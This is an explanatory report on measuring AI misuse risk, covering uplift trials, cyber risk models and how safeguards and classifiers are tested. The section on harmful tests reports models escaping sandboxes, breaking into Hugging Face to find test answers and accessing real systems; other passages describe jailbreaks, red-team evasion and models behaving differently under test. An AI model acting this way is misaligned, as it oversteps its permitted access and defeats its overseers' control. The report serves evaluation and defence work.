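Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Its result is decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

Methodologists disagree about which errors such trials should guard against most. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, to avoid false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a danger, so they recommend the looser 0.05 and enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. They also say that researchers should have to show that any effect lies below a limit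 set in advance before claiming a model is safe. Their priorities suit release decisions better, since overlooking a real danger would usually do more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard.

Some trials draw conclusions about uplift that their design cannot support. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people used the developer's model and ten used a rival's to plan a hazardous laboratory project. The report concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. Nobody worked without a model, so the trial could compare the two models but could not measure the uplift from either.

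### Why a score is usually a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails in one set-up might still succeed in a different one. *Elicitation* is the effort testers put into finding a set-up that works, and it can change the result a great deal.

A model's score depends partly on how much computing power it can use. When AISI calculates time horizons, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text) per task so that it can compare them over time. It acknowledges that this understates what they can do. It allows 100 million tokens on the cyber ranges, and scores were still rising at that limit. Better prompts, further training, better *scaffolds* (the software that lets a model use tools, take notes and try again) and later versions of the same model can also raise scores. An updated Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten,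 and solved a second range that the earlier version had failed to solve.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 83%.

Against a real company the chance would be lower, because the first failure might alert the defenders.

Trials with people can also underestimate what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed the novices using them, so a more skilful user could have got better results from the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

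Scores can also be too high if the answers leaked into the training data or the model cheated. Even when a score is a lower bound for the tested task, it may not be one for other tasks. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten may understate how well it can attack an undefended practice network but overstate how well it would do against a bank. A model that recognises a test may also change its behaviour, which can distort its score in either direction.

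### Why testers need a version without safeguards

Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses half of them at random, so it scores 40%. Someone who finds a way around the refusals, or steals the model and trains them away, can get correct answers to 80% of the questions. The 40% score mixes capability with propensity, and a developer that relied on it would underestimate the harm possible if the safeguard failed.

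To measure a harmful capability, testers ask for a version of the model with its refusals reduced and its classifiers switched off. AISI tested the two Astra models this way, and Hong and colleagues also used models without safety classifiers. The results show how much harmful capability the safeguards need to block, and testing the finished product then shows how much they do block. The difference between the two results can be small. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from models that had safeguards.

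### What the results do for priorities

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that an impressive score does not yet mean uplift for any particular person. Amazon and a consultancy, Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write plans for fictional attacks with four types of weapon. Some used an unreleased model, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan with the internet and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the model raised a grade by at least a tenth of its scale, and by a statistically significant amount, for both new and revised plans.

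| Type of weapon | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The model's instruction was about equally impressive in the chemical and radiological cases, but it met the test for material uplift only in the radiological one. Amazon concentrated on radiological weapons, though it might have started with chemical ones if it had looked only at the middle column. It gave the model additional training, improved the content filter and repeated the study, and the model no longer crossed the threshold. Because the definition of uplift was demanding, a "no" in the table does not rule out risk, and the revised plans came close to the threshold on the practical side of chemical attacks. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are expert opinion about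 what would have worked.

Results for novices do not apply to other users. A model that can troubleshoot a failed experiment may help novices a lot because they lack skill, but they would still need materials and a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for each group. Organised groups can turn information into action more easily because they can pool their skills and equipment. Insiders can get past verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards in the model less effective against them. States gain proportionally less because they already have experts, but a small improvement to a large weapons programme could matter more than a large improvement to an amateur's plan that is unlikely to work. A developer that finds uplift mainly among novices has good reason to improve its refusals and filters. If the uplift is mainly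 among trained specialists, blocking the whole subject would also shut out legitimate scientists, so checking who gets access may be the better measure.

Specialists can save effort by identifying the *bottleneck*, the step at which most would-be attackers fail. A model that excels at every other step may add little risk if it doesn't help with this one, so a modest improvement at the bottleneck deserves attention first. How much harm that improvement would cause has to be calculated separately.

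Finally, a developer needs its tests to show how soon a mitigation must be ready. Good trials are too slow to provide this on their own. The laboratory study cost $1.9m and took four people more than a year, during which four new leading models came out. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes a large trial about twice a year, with benchmarks to cover the models in between, and advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgent. New classifiers probably take months to develop. If a developer expects a dangerous capability within four months and starts work now on a safeguard that takes six, the safeguard would be ready about two months too late.

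Defenders also have limited time before a capability reaches freely downloadable models, whose use no company can supervise. AISI found that two recent downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, but cautioned that the same gap might not hold for the larger jumps in capability that followed. If it does, defenders have roughly half a year to patch their systems after a capability appears in a closed model.

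### When the test itself causes harm

Testing a model by removing its safeguards and telling it to break into a system is dangerous if the test environment is not properly sealed. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that models had acted on real computer systems during tests.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the test's answers. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no connection. On 4 August, AISI reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately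 included internet access.

Such events are rare in any one run, but testers do many runs. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six among the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Cyber tests also reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, the same behaviour that leads a model beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. OpenAI also took the break-in as evidence that the skills its models had shown on simulated networks carry over to real ones.

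Both companies changed how they test. OpenAI shut down the unreleased prototype involved and tightened the controls on its research systems, which slowed its work somewhat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused its cyber tests of unreleased models and moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation. It also added a classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

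Anthropic now asks outside testers to do much the same. Before each evaluation, they should confirm that the environment is sealed, and during it they should watch the model's actions as they happen. They should tell the model what it must not touch, as an instruction rather than a description of the set-up. They should also check that every task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task tends to try another way to complete it. Internet access is off by default. If a test needs it, Anthropic and the tester first consider whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its agreed limits.

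## How does a capability score become an estimate of harm?

A test can show that an AI model is able to take over a small company's network. To estimate the resulting harm, a developer also needs to know how many criminals would use the AI, how often they would try, what else could stop them and what each success would cost the victim.

Most AI companies set a capability threshold and add safeguards once a model crosses it, without first estimating the risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient, without measuring the risk itself.

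SaferAI, the French non-profit that led the work, tried to fill this gap for cyberattacks with a risk model it published in December 2025.

### From scenario to annual loss

SaferAI first sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, grading attackers on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND that runs from amateurs to the best units of the most capable states. There were too many combinations to study, so the team kept those that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to benefit from AI. Nine scenarios remained: invoice fraud by phishing, data theft using bought passwords, the theft and sale of logins, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and against large companies, sabotage of small and of large infrastructure, and espionage by a state.

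The expected loss per year in each scenario is

L = N × A × P × D

Here N is the number of attackers, A the attempts each makes in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage from a success. In an invented ransomware scenario, 100 gangs each make 50 attacks a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is

100 × 50 × 0.1 × $200,000 = $100m a year.

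SaferAI estimates N and A separately because AI could bring in new criminals or make the existing ones busier.

To estimate P, it breaks the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that lists 14 aims an attacker may pursue, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving through the network. The attack fails if any necessary step fails, so

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of a step given that the attacker has completed the one before. If the invented gangs get in half the time, then gain privileges half the time, then spread half the time, and finally encrypt the files 80% of the time, P is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%. The condition matters because a gang that has already got in is probably more skilled than the average gang, and so more likely to manage the next step.

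The first set of estimates is for a world without useful AI. SaferAI based these on police, government and security-industry figures, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and had an expert review the estimates. The data are poor because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks.

### From benchmark to scenario

SaferAI then re-estimated the factors for attackers who have AI. It examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench, that AI had not yet mastered and whose tasks could be ranked by difficulty. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Experts estimated how likely the attackers would be to complete a given step if they had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones.

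The method therefore reduces an AI model's results to the hardest task it can solve, which is a crude summary. For example, OpenAI's o3 solved five of the 47 BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones.

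Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and SaferAI fits a probability distribution to them. It then combines the distributions by *Monte Carlo sampling*. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely the expected loss is to exceed any given amount. Each draw uses a single expert because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others. Mixing experts within a draw would cancel out some of that pessimism and make the final range too narrow.

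### What the experts estimated

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, because there were ten factors and five benchmark tasks for each. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and made all their estimates again. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI says this process costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks per scenario.

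Some of the answers were odd. One expert's estimate for a factor was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same figure for every task, however hard. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more about quantities when the hypothetical AI was more capable.

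For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it prompted to answer as five different specialists. It also used these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario so it could compare their estimates with the human experts'. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated experts' quantities were up to 70% lower. Although the groups agreed closely on most of the parts, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

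With the best AI of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulated experts predicted that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which removed rare, very large losses from the average. The second explanation has nothing to do with AI's effect on crime, so the falls are not good evidence that AI makes those attacks less dangerous.

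The seven rises are also weaker evidence than they seem, because SaferAI deliberately picked scenarios in which it expected AI to help, and nearly all the estimates came from a single AI model. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which is central to the phishing scenario. SaferAI recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions, but thinks comparisons between risks can help to set priorities.

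SaferAI has not yet checked its estimates against records of real attacks. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk*, an insurer's summary of its claims in the first half of 2026, offers them a little support. It says AI is making phishing and social engineering dramatically more effective, but the most advanced AI-run attacks of the period did not affect the insurer's claims. Resilience has a commercial interest in the subject, and its customers may not be typical.

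### How the estimates have aged

SaferAI's estimates for "state of the art" AI assume that attackers have the abilities of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench and o3 on BountyBench. Both models are now far behind the leading ones. The Bank for International Settlements reports that Anthropic's Mythos passed 68.6% of expert-level cyber tasks in AISI's tests, more than any model before it, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did even better a few weeks later. Newer models have since taken over AISI's better-defended practice network. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for a response in a December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive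 cyber capability demands a response*.

The benchmarks are also becoming too easy. Scores on Cybench rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025, so today's best models can probably solve nearly all of it. SaferAI also estimated the risk from an AI that has mastered both benchmarks. These estimates are considerably higher, and are now probably more accurate. But they are also the highest the method can produce, so once a model can solve the hardest task, every more capable successor gets the same risk estimate.

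SaferAI says the method's main limitation is probably its reliance on two benchmarks, and it is adding evidence from cyber ranges and incident records. Finding experts who know both AI and cybersecurity is likely to be a bigger obstacle to updating the estimates than money. At $10,000 per scenario, human estimates for all nine scenarios would cost $90,000, which is very little for a large AI company.

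### What drives the increase

A developer or a defender can use such a risk model to see where an increase comes from. Suppose AI changes the invented ransomware scenario as follows:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Natural logarithm | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 29.5% |
| Attempts each | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.182 | 13.2% |
| Probability of success | 10% | 20% | 2 | 0.693 | 50.4% |
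| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 | 0.095 | 6.9% |
| **Expected loss** | **$100m** | **$396m** | **3.96** | **1.376** | **100%** |

Dividing up the extra $296m is awkward because the factors multiply. Doubling the probability of success adds $100m if it happens before the other changes and $198m if it happens after them. *Shapley attribution*, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. SaferAI applies it to the logarithm of the risk. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each factor adds the same amount in every order and there is nothing left to average. If u is the number by which AI multiplies a factor, that factor's share of the rise is

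ln(u) / Σ ln(u)

Success therefore accounts for about half of the rise. (If AI lowers a factor, its logarithm is negative. SaferAI then divides by the sum of the absolute values, and the factor gets a negative share.)

None of the four factors dominated across SaferAI's nine scenarios, and the number of attempts was never the largest driver. Priorities therefore have to be set separately for each type of attack.

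Reducing a smaller driver of risk can save more per dollar than reducing the largest one. Bringing the success rate back to 10% would save $198m a year, and bringing the number of gangs back to 100 would save $132m. If the first costs $40m and the second $10m, the first saves $4.95 for every dollar spent and the second saves $13.20. The best target may even be a factor that AI has barely changed. Better backups that halve the damage from each attack would also save $198m a year, although damage accounts for only 7% of the rise in risk. Shapley attribution helps in deciding what to watch because it explains why risk went up, but like the nuclear engineers' importance measures, it leaves out cost.

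SaferAI uses a similar calculation to find the steps at which attackers fail most often. It takes −ln(p) for each step, where p is the chance that the attacker succeeds, and divides it by the total for all the steps. In the invented attack without AI, the three steps with a 50% chance account for 30% of the difficulty each, and encryption accounts for 10%. In the scenario that human experts estimated, gaining privileges was a bigger obstacle than moving through the network for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with the AI of late 2025. A company planning a defence that will take a year to install should therefore consider which steps will be hard for attackers when it is installed, as well as which are hard now.

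The risk model has one large omission for anyone choosing safeguards, which is that it contains none. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because determined ones could usually get around the protections at the time. They suggest adding a factor for the probability of getting access. In the invented scenario, a safeguard that denied the AI's help to three-quarters of attackers would leave an expected loss of roughly

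$100m + 0.25 × $296m = $174m.

The safeguard would stop 75% of the misuse but prevent only 56% of the loss, because the gangs caused $100m of damage without AI. A calculation like this would address the complaint that nobody knows how much a mitigation reduces risk, provided somebody has measured how often attackers get past the safeguard.

### Bands, tiers and thresholds

Many organisations use something coarser than a dollar figure. One option is to sort probabilities and severities into bands. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues with probability bands that span orders of magnitude and harm levels from marginal to globally catastrophic. It estimates the probability of a harmful scenario as

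P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

and combines the result with severity in a ten-level matrix. Britain's National Risk Register also plots likelihood against impact, which lets officials compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

Bands are easier to defend than exact figures when experts disagree by a factor of ten, but most improvements are too small to change the band. If each band covers a factor of ten and the estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere in it on a logarithmic scale, a mitigation that halves the probability of harm has only about a 30% chance of moving the risk into a lower band. A developer could make several worthwhile improvements in a row without changing its rating. Bands are precise enough for deciding which of many risks to study first, but not for choosing between two filters.

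Developers can use an estimate of harm to assign a model to a *risk tier*, a category of expected harm for which they have decided in advance what they will do, from adding safeguards to halting development. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of experts at Oxford that tried to lay the basis for a common standard. It recommends numerical tiers where risk can be estimated reasonably well, as in cybersecurity. Where estimates are too uncertain, it recommends defining the tiers by scenarios, with partial versions of a disaster marking the lower tiers, and using capabilities only if scenarios do not work either.

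Caputo and colleagues also want a safety buffer below each boundary, so that a measurement error does not put a dangerous system in too low a tier. The buffer should be wider when the measurement is less certain and the tier is more serious. For example, if the boundary is an expected loss of $1bn a year and the estimate could be too low by a factor of five, only systems with estimates below $200m should go in the lower tier. The buffer gives developers a reason to measure more precisely, because a system with a more certain estimate can be closer to the boundary and still go in the lower tier.

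Tiers can work with a "risk budget", which lets a company choose any mitigations that reduce the risk enough. This rewards cheap, effective mitigations, but it depends on trustworthy estimates of how much each one reduces risk. Alternatively, a regulator can require particular mitigations in each tier, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the science is immature or if regulators do not trust companies to weigh cost against risk.

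Capability thresholds are simpler still, and most companies use them. OpenAI, for example, set one at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Developers can test for a capability before release without estimating how many terrorists there are. But SaferAI objects that words like "meaningful" are vague enough to be reinterpreted when a threshold becomes inconvenient. Its earlier essay *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* adds that a company that sets such a threshold is also choosing how much risk to accept, even if it doesn't realise it. In a typical argument the essay describes, one person thinks a company's safeguards are inadequate because an attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at 5% and considers this acceptable. Although they seem to be arguing about safeguards, they actually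 disagree about how much risk is tolerable, which no capability test could settle.

Companies can get part of the benefit of a risk model without putting numbers in it. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to write detailed threat scenarios that name the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the stages of the attack and its impact, and to identify the bottlenecks where AI could help the attacker most. SaferAI's first steps are much the same. Companies can use a written scenario to find a crucial stage they have no test for, but not to estimate how many attacks a year a safeguard at that stage would prevent.

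### The argument over false precision

The main argument for estimating risk in numbers is that the estimates can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, its builders have to explain why, whereas a prediction that risk will rise "significantly" fits almost any outcome. Numbers also make it easier to locate a disagreement. Two experts who both call a risk "high" may find that one expects 200 gangs and the other 2,000. Regulators can also set numerical limits, as in American aviation, where the rules limit catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours.

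As the reactor study showed, it is possible to estimate the risk of a disaster without having experienced one. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. But an insurer's willingness to commit to a price does not show that the price is accurate.

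Critics reply that people trust numbers too much. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) favours quantification but warns of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give figures too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. Multiplying many estimates makes this problem worse because their errors can compound. If each of ten factors is 20% too high, the result is more than six times too high. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the typical error is only a factor of about 1.8. But experts who share the same assumptions are likely to err in the same direction, so a sixfold error is a real possibility.

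A risk model can also leave out something important, and better estimates of its parts will not fix that. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* pointed out that the number of attacks might rise sharply if they became very profitable, and that victims who were losing a lot of money would improve their defences. SaferAI's risk model includes neither effect, because it holds defences constant and treats the factors as independent. The commenter would prefer to describe the AI to experts and ask them to estimate the total damage directly, as surveys already do for harms that nobody has modelled. He argued that experts who agree on the parts but not on the total must disagree about how the parts combine, and that a fixed formula hides this disagreement.

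SaferAI answered that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that people who are asked for a total may each be imagining a different scenario. It conceded that it did not know whether the benefit of narrow questions remains once the answers are multiplied together. It would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use one to check the other. That seems the right approach, and the check would take little extra work, since the same experts could answer one more question. If their direct estimate of the total were five times the calculated one, the formula would probably be missing something. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, still listed the structure of risk models, the use of evidence, and validation among the unsolved problems.

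How much precision a developer needs depends on the decision. Suppose the number of gangs without AI in the invented scenario should be 300, not 100, and every other figure is right. The loss with AI is then $1.19bn a year instead of $396m, which could easily change a decision about whether to release the AI. But, as with the causes of reactor accidents, the error does not affect the choice between lowering the success rate and improving backups, because the savings from both triple.

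## How can a developer tell whether a safeguard works?

A developer can test the same system with and without the safeguard, using people who try hard to get past it. Working out from the difference how much the safeguard reduces harm takes more work, because most safeguards slow misuse down rather than make it impossible. Their effect on risk therefore depends on how many attackers run out of time or patience.

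### Before and after

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., July 2025) showed what information is lost when a company reports only one of the two tests. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested four models that are now long out of date. They first asked chemistry questions relevant to weapons but harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote these questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

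| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous in the middle column, but GPT-4o complied more than three times as often. The last column alone makes o1 look as safe as Gemini, even though anyone who broke o1's safeguards or stole the model would have got much better answers. GPT-4o needed better refusals, while o1 mainly needed protection against theft and tampering.

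At the time, most companies did not publish tests of both the finished product and a version that seldom refused requests. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported only tests of versions that seldom refused, Google reported only tests of the finished product for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek reported neither for R1.

The case study also has gaps. The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used the harmless questions as a substitute. A compliance rate doesn't show whether the dangerous answers were correct, or how long a model would continue to refuse someone who kept trying.

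### Five steps for testing a safeguard

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a fuller procedure in five steps:

1. **State the requirement.** A usage policy might forbid customers to use the model for cyberattacks. The matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. It should name the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them.
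2. **List the safeguards.** Some stop a person who has access to the system from getting harmful help. Others keep dangerous people from getting access at all, and a third group keeps the rest effective over time.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can come from red teams, fixed sets of harmful prompts or automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of it or check what the developer collected.
4. **Plan regular reassessment**, since attackers find new methods after release.
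5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough**, and write down why, so that outsiders can criticise the reasoning.

The first step is to specify whom the safeguard has to stop, which is easy to skip but probably the most useful step. Without it, a developer can't tell whether a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests is good enough. That rate may be enough against a curious teenager, but a determined group that sends thousands of requests would still get many answers.

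The principles leave it to the developer to work out how much harm the evidence implies.

### From a red team's effort to residual risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tell whether a safeguard works. Its example is a developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means spending more than two weeks on the project.

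Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help such a person would need. The developer then pays a red team to get those requests answered despite the safeguards. The developer records how long each tester takes and grades every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This gives a curve for each tester that shows how the number of requests fulfilled rises with the hours spent.

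A developer needs to test account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for weaknesses. Instead of banning testers in the main test, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks on new accounts, and its results show how large the penalty should be.

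The next step is to add the time spent evading safeguards to the time the attack would take anyway. Suppose an attacker with an unprotected model needs four weeks to reach a certain chance of success, and getting the same answers out of the protected model takes six weeks more. The attacker then reaches that chance after ten weeks. In symbols,

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of the attacker's requests that have been answered, Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per week with the unprotected model, and E(r) is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. The chance of success for an attacker who spends time t is p_pre(t) with the unprotected model and p_post(t) with the protected one. Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a random variable because some attackers will evade the safeguards faster than others.

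The yearly risk in each situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a success, and f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates R with p_none(t), the chance of success without any AI assistant, and again with p_post(t). The uplift that remains is

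U(post) = R(post) − R(none)

The formula for R(none) in the published paper mistakenly uses p_pre, the curve for the unprotected model. Under the paper's own definitions, it should use p_none.

In a hypothetical case, attackers make 100 attempts a year and each success does $10m of damage. For every week they work with the model, they must spend another week and a half evading its safeguards.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
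|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 40% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 weeks | 40% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 25 weeks | 20% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| **Average** | | **1%** | **3%** | **1.4%** |

The expected damage is

- without AI: 100 × $10m × 1% = $10m a year
- with unprotected AI: 100 × $10m × 3% = $30m a year
- with protected AI: 100 × $10m × 1.4% = $14m a year

The safeguard therefore lowers the uplift from $20m to $4m, a reduction of 80%. Total damage falls by only 53%, because the baseline risk of $10m remains. Someone who followed the formula as printed would put the risk without AI at $30m and wrongly conclude that the protected model prevents $16m of damage a year.

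All of the remaining $4m comes from attackers who will spend ten weeks. Those who will spend only four run out of time, and those who will spend 25 do no better than they would without AI. If every attacker were willing to spend ten weeks, the same safeguard, with the same red-team results, would remove only half of the uplift. The developer therefore needs a good estimate of how long attackers will keep trying as well as a good red team, and it can't get that estimate by testing the model.

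The calculation depends on six assumptions:

- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of effort.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The AI affects risk only through the time an attack takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model.
- They make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more.

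Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but think a developer can allow for that by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. The weakest assumption seems to be that the number of attempts is fixed. In SaferAI's model of cybercrime, AI can bring in new attackers. If the protected model's existence raised the number of attempts from 100 to 150, expected damage would be $21m and the uplift $11m, nearly three times the original estimate.

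### Making the case that the risk is acceptable

The developer can use the estimate in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. In the invented example, the protected model would meet a limit of $5m of uplift a year but not one of $3m.

Clymer and colleagues break the argument into claims that a reviewer can check separately. The developer must show that the model creates no other serious route to harm, that any errors in the tests overstate the risk, that the developer will notice and correct a rise in risk soon enough, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

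Members of the red team should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for and have at least the same resources. The developer should pay them well for breaking the safeguards, and they should own no shares in the company. The developer also shouldn't train the safeguards on the red team's attacks, apart from routine repairs it would make after release. Otherwise the safeguards would look stronger against these testers than against anyone else. The model also has to behave in the test as it does in ordinary use.

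A classifier's test results don't apply to chats where it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later had a model check everything people had typed during the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

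The method works best for harms that require weeks of help. If a few answers are enough, the safeguards barely delay attackers, and the developer may have no time to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. They also call their uplift calculation a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, and warn that choosing the most pessimistic value for every input would produce false alarms and needless restrictions.

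### Classifiers that block

Most published results for real safeguards don't include an estimate of harm. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
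| VCT, a set of virology troubleshooting questions | 72.3% |
| Material from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning | 100% |
| 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Attacks that had succeeded against an early version | 98.3% |

The rows differ largely because they use different tests. The two question sets deliberately leave out the most dangerous material, so a good classifier should let some of the questions through. The last two rows cover only known kinds of attack, so they don't show how well the classifiers would block a new kind. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a newer classifier blocks over 99% of attempts, but this figure too is limited, because it covers only the one technique that had prompted US export controls on the models.

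The effort red-teamers need to break a safeguard is more informative. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them got answers to all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Their answers earned about 69% as many points for detail as an unprotected model's, although Anthropic notes that participants usually stopped once they had a passing score.

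Fifty hours is little more than a working week, far less than the six weeks in the invented case. But the average covers only the four skilled people who succeeded, and a novice might never succeed. The time taken also matters much less once somebody publishes a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject, because everyone else can then use it with almost no effort. Anthropic was relying on finding and fixing such jailbreaks quickly.

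Anthropic also used larger classifiers in the challenge than in its product and allowed them more false alarms, so the product may have been easier to beat. It did not try to estimate how much harm the classifiers would prevent, arguing that no solid real-world statistics exist for the risk. Its looser goal was to put "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely attacks. That position is defensible for 2025, but it leaves no way to tell whether another $1m would do more good if spent on these classifiers or elsewhere.

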